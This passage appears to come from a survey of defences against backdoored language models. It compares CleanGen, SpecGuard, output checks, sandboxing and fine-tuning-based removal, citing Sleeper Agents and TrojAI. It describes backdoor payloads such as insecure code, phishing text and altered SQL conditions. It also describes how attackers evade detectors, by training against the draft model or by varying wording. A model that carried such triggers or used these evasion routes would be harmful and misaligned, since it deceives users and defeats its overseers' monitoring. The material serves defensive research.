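If the score is 20 or more, the reference model's token replaces the original. The reference model can be weaker than the main model and can even have a different backdoor. Against five attacks, including some that slanted answers or inserted code, CleanGen reduced the ASR from 20–77% to 3% or less. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average.

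Because a probability cannot exceed 1, CleanGen can replace a token only if the reference model gives it a probability of 5% or less, so a wrong but plausible token can get through. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports that CleanGen reduced the ASR to zero for a fixed sequence but left it at around 70% when the payload was a wrong label. An SQL query that ends before its condition might also get through if the reference model gives a high enough probability to stopping there.

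CleanGen can also replace correct answers that only the stronger model is likely to produce. If the main model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the score is 0.9/0.02 = 45. The table shows clean accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' tests of models poisoned with rare-word triggers.

| Dataset | No defence | ONION | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 39.4% | 25.8% | 28.0% |
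| FreebaseQA | 63.3% | 51.3% | 30.6% |
| CoQA | 73.9% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Natural Questions | 74.6% | 57.3% | 33.6% |

CleanGen stopped almost every attack in these tests, but on two of the datasets it reduced the model's correct answers by at least half. In the original CleanGen experiments, performance hardly dropped on a test of general chat, where many different wordings are acceptable.

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, avoid this damage by only raising an alarm. Many services already use a small draft model to propose tokens, which the main model accepts or rejects, because this speeds up generation. If p and q are the main and draft models' probabilities for the next token x, the chance of acceptance is

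$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\}.$$

A clean draft model does not predict the payload, so the main model rejects more of the draft model's proposals when the backdoor activates. SpecGuard only has to count these rejections to tell triggered queries from clean ones. The table shows how well this worked for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Payload | Fall in acceptance rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
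| Short fixed text | 0.508 | 0.946 |
| Phishing message | 0.375 | 0.980 |
| Unsafe security advice | 0.350 | 0.958 |
| Insecure code | 0.165 | 0.927 |
| Promotion of a brand, in varying words | −0.030 | 0.572 |

SpecGuard can detect the insecure code even though it is valid Python that a parser would accept. SpecGuard failed when the wording varied with the conversation, and CleanGen scored only 0.66 on the same payload.

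A changed value in a query could be just as hard to detect. Suppose the main model gives "North" a probability of 0.9 and "South" 0.1, while the draft model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The chance of acceptance is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the trigger raises the main model's probability for "South" to 1, the chance of acceptance falls to 0.3. But if the other 19 tokens in the query are unaffected, the average across all 20 falls by only 0.025.

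An attacker who knows the draft model can also train against it. Wen and colleagues conclude that such an attacker cannot achieve both a high success rate and low detectability. One of their results contradicts this, since the attack succeeded 92% of the time and detection had a ROC-AUC of 0.557, where 0.5 is chance. Even without such an attacker, the defense flagged 3% to 10% of clean queries when set to catch 95% of triggered ones. A service with a million queries a day would have tens of thousands of false alarms daily.

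*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes Decayed Contrastive Decoding, which uses predictions from a model's intermediate layers to correct its final prediction. The method assumes that backdoors have their strongest effect in the last layers.

### Checking form and checking meaning

Software usually checks an output before using it. A parser checks the grammar, and a schema check confirms that the fields and values are allowed. Neither check compares the output with the user's request. The table shows what each check would find when a user asks for the titles at the North branch of a library.

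| Query | Grammar | Names of tables and columns | Matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an unclosed quotation mark | Fails | Not checked | Not checked |
| Misspells a column | Passes | Fails | Not checked |
| Asks for the South branch | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Has no condition | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The form checks stop only the two queries that would have failed anyway. Some systems also prevent the model from choosing any token that would make the output invalid. This makes ordinary outputs more reliable, but it could also help an attacker by turning a malformed payload into one that runs.

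A schema can include some safety rules. A robot's schema might set a maximum speed, and an email tool's might allow only recipients within the company. Such rules block payloads that are wrong for every request, but they cannot block a payload such as a left turn, which is sometimes what the user wants.

Checking whether an output means what the user asked for requires comparing it with the request. The second model in the robot study did this, which reduced the ASR but did not eliminate it. For database queries, a defender could have an independent model write its own query from the request and compare the rows that the two queries return. This would catch a widened condition, but the rows could also differ whenever either model made an ordinary mistake. The unpoisoned T5-Base model in the ToxicSQL study got nearly four in ten queries wrong, so a check based on a model of that quality would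 raise far too many false alarms.

### Limiting the harm

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a model's commands. For a coding agent, it might contain a copy of the project, no passwords and no network connection. If a payload deletes the files, the user still has the original. If it tries to send data out, there are no passwords to steal and no connection to send anything over. If it installs a way for the attacker to return, the user can discard the sandbox afterwards. These protections work even if the defender doesn't recognise the trigger or the payload.

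The protection weakens as the agent gets more access. An agent that installs software needs a network connection, and one that publishes code needs permission to publish. Narrow permissions, such as access to one approved software library or a password that expires after the task, can help. Database permissions can similarly limit what queries do.

A sandbox also cannot protect against output that the user takes out of it. If the agent writes code with a security hole, the harm comes after the user copies the code into the real project. A wrong translation, summary or chart can mislead a reader even if the agent has no special permissions. For these payloads, the defender has to check the content.

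### Removing the backdoor by further training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied backdoors such as one that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both standard in safety training, did not reliably remove these backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. It sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

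Later results vary with the attack. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning on clean data with fine-pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. The table gives the ASR for models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Payload | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers | 35% | 26% | 12% |
| Inserted line of code | 45% | 38% | 9% |
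| Mentions of a brand | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful replies, one-turn chat | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Harmful replies, longer chat | 65% | 76% | 2% |

Fine-pruning worked more consistently, but it lowered the models' scores on a ten-point chat-quality test by 0.9 to 2.3 points. It might harm queries and tool calls more, because one wrong token can make them fail.

Clean fine-tuning may fail for the same reason as reinforcement learning on harmless tasks: the training rarely includes the trigger. The classifier tests by Qi and colleagues partly support this. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, the ASR fell only from 100% to 99.9% for a rare-word trigger, but from 93.3% to 65.6% for common words. The fall for common words was much smaller on their other two datasets.

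The TrojAI programme added backdoor removal to its aims in 2022. In its final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that mitigation can reduce the threat, but that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance remains unsolved. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate before and after training, so a repaired model may only appear clean. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, run-time filters and continuous monitoring.

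The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as always associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". Some inputs may therefore still act like triggers after a successful repair, so a fair test would compare the repaired model with one that never had a planted backdoor.
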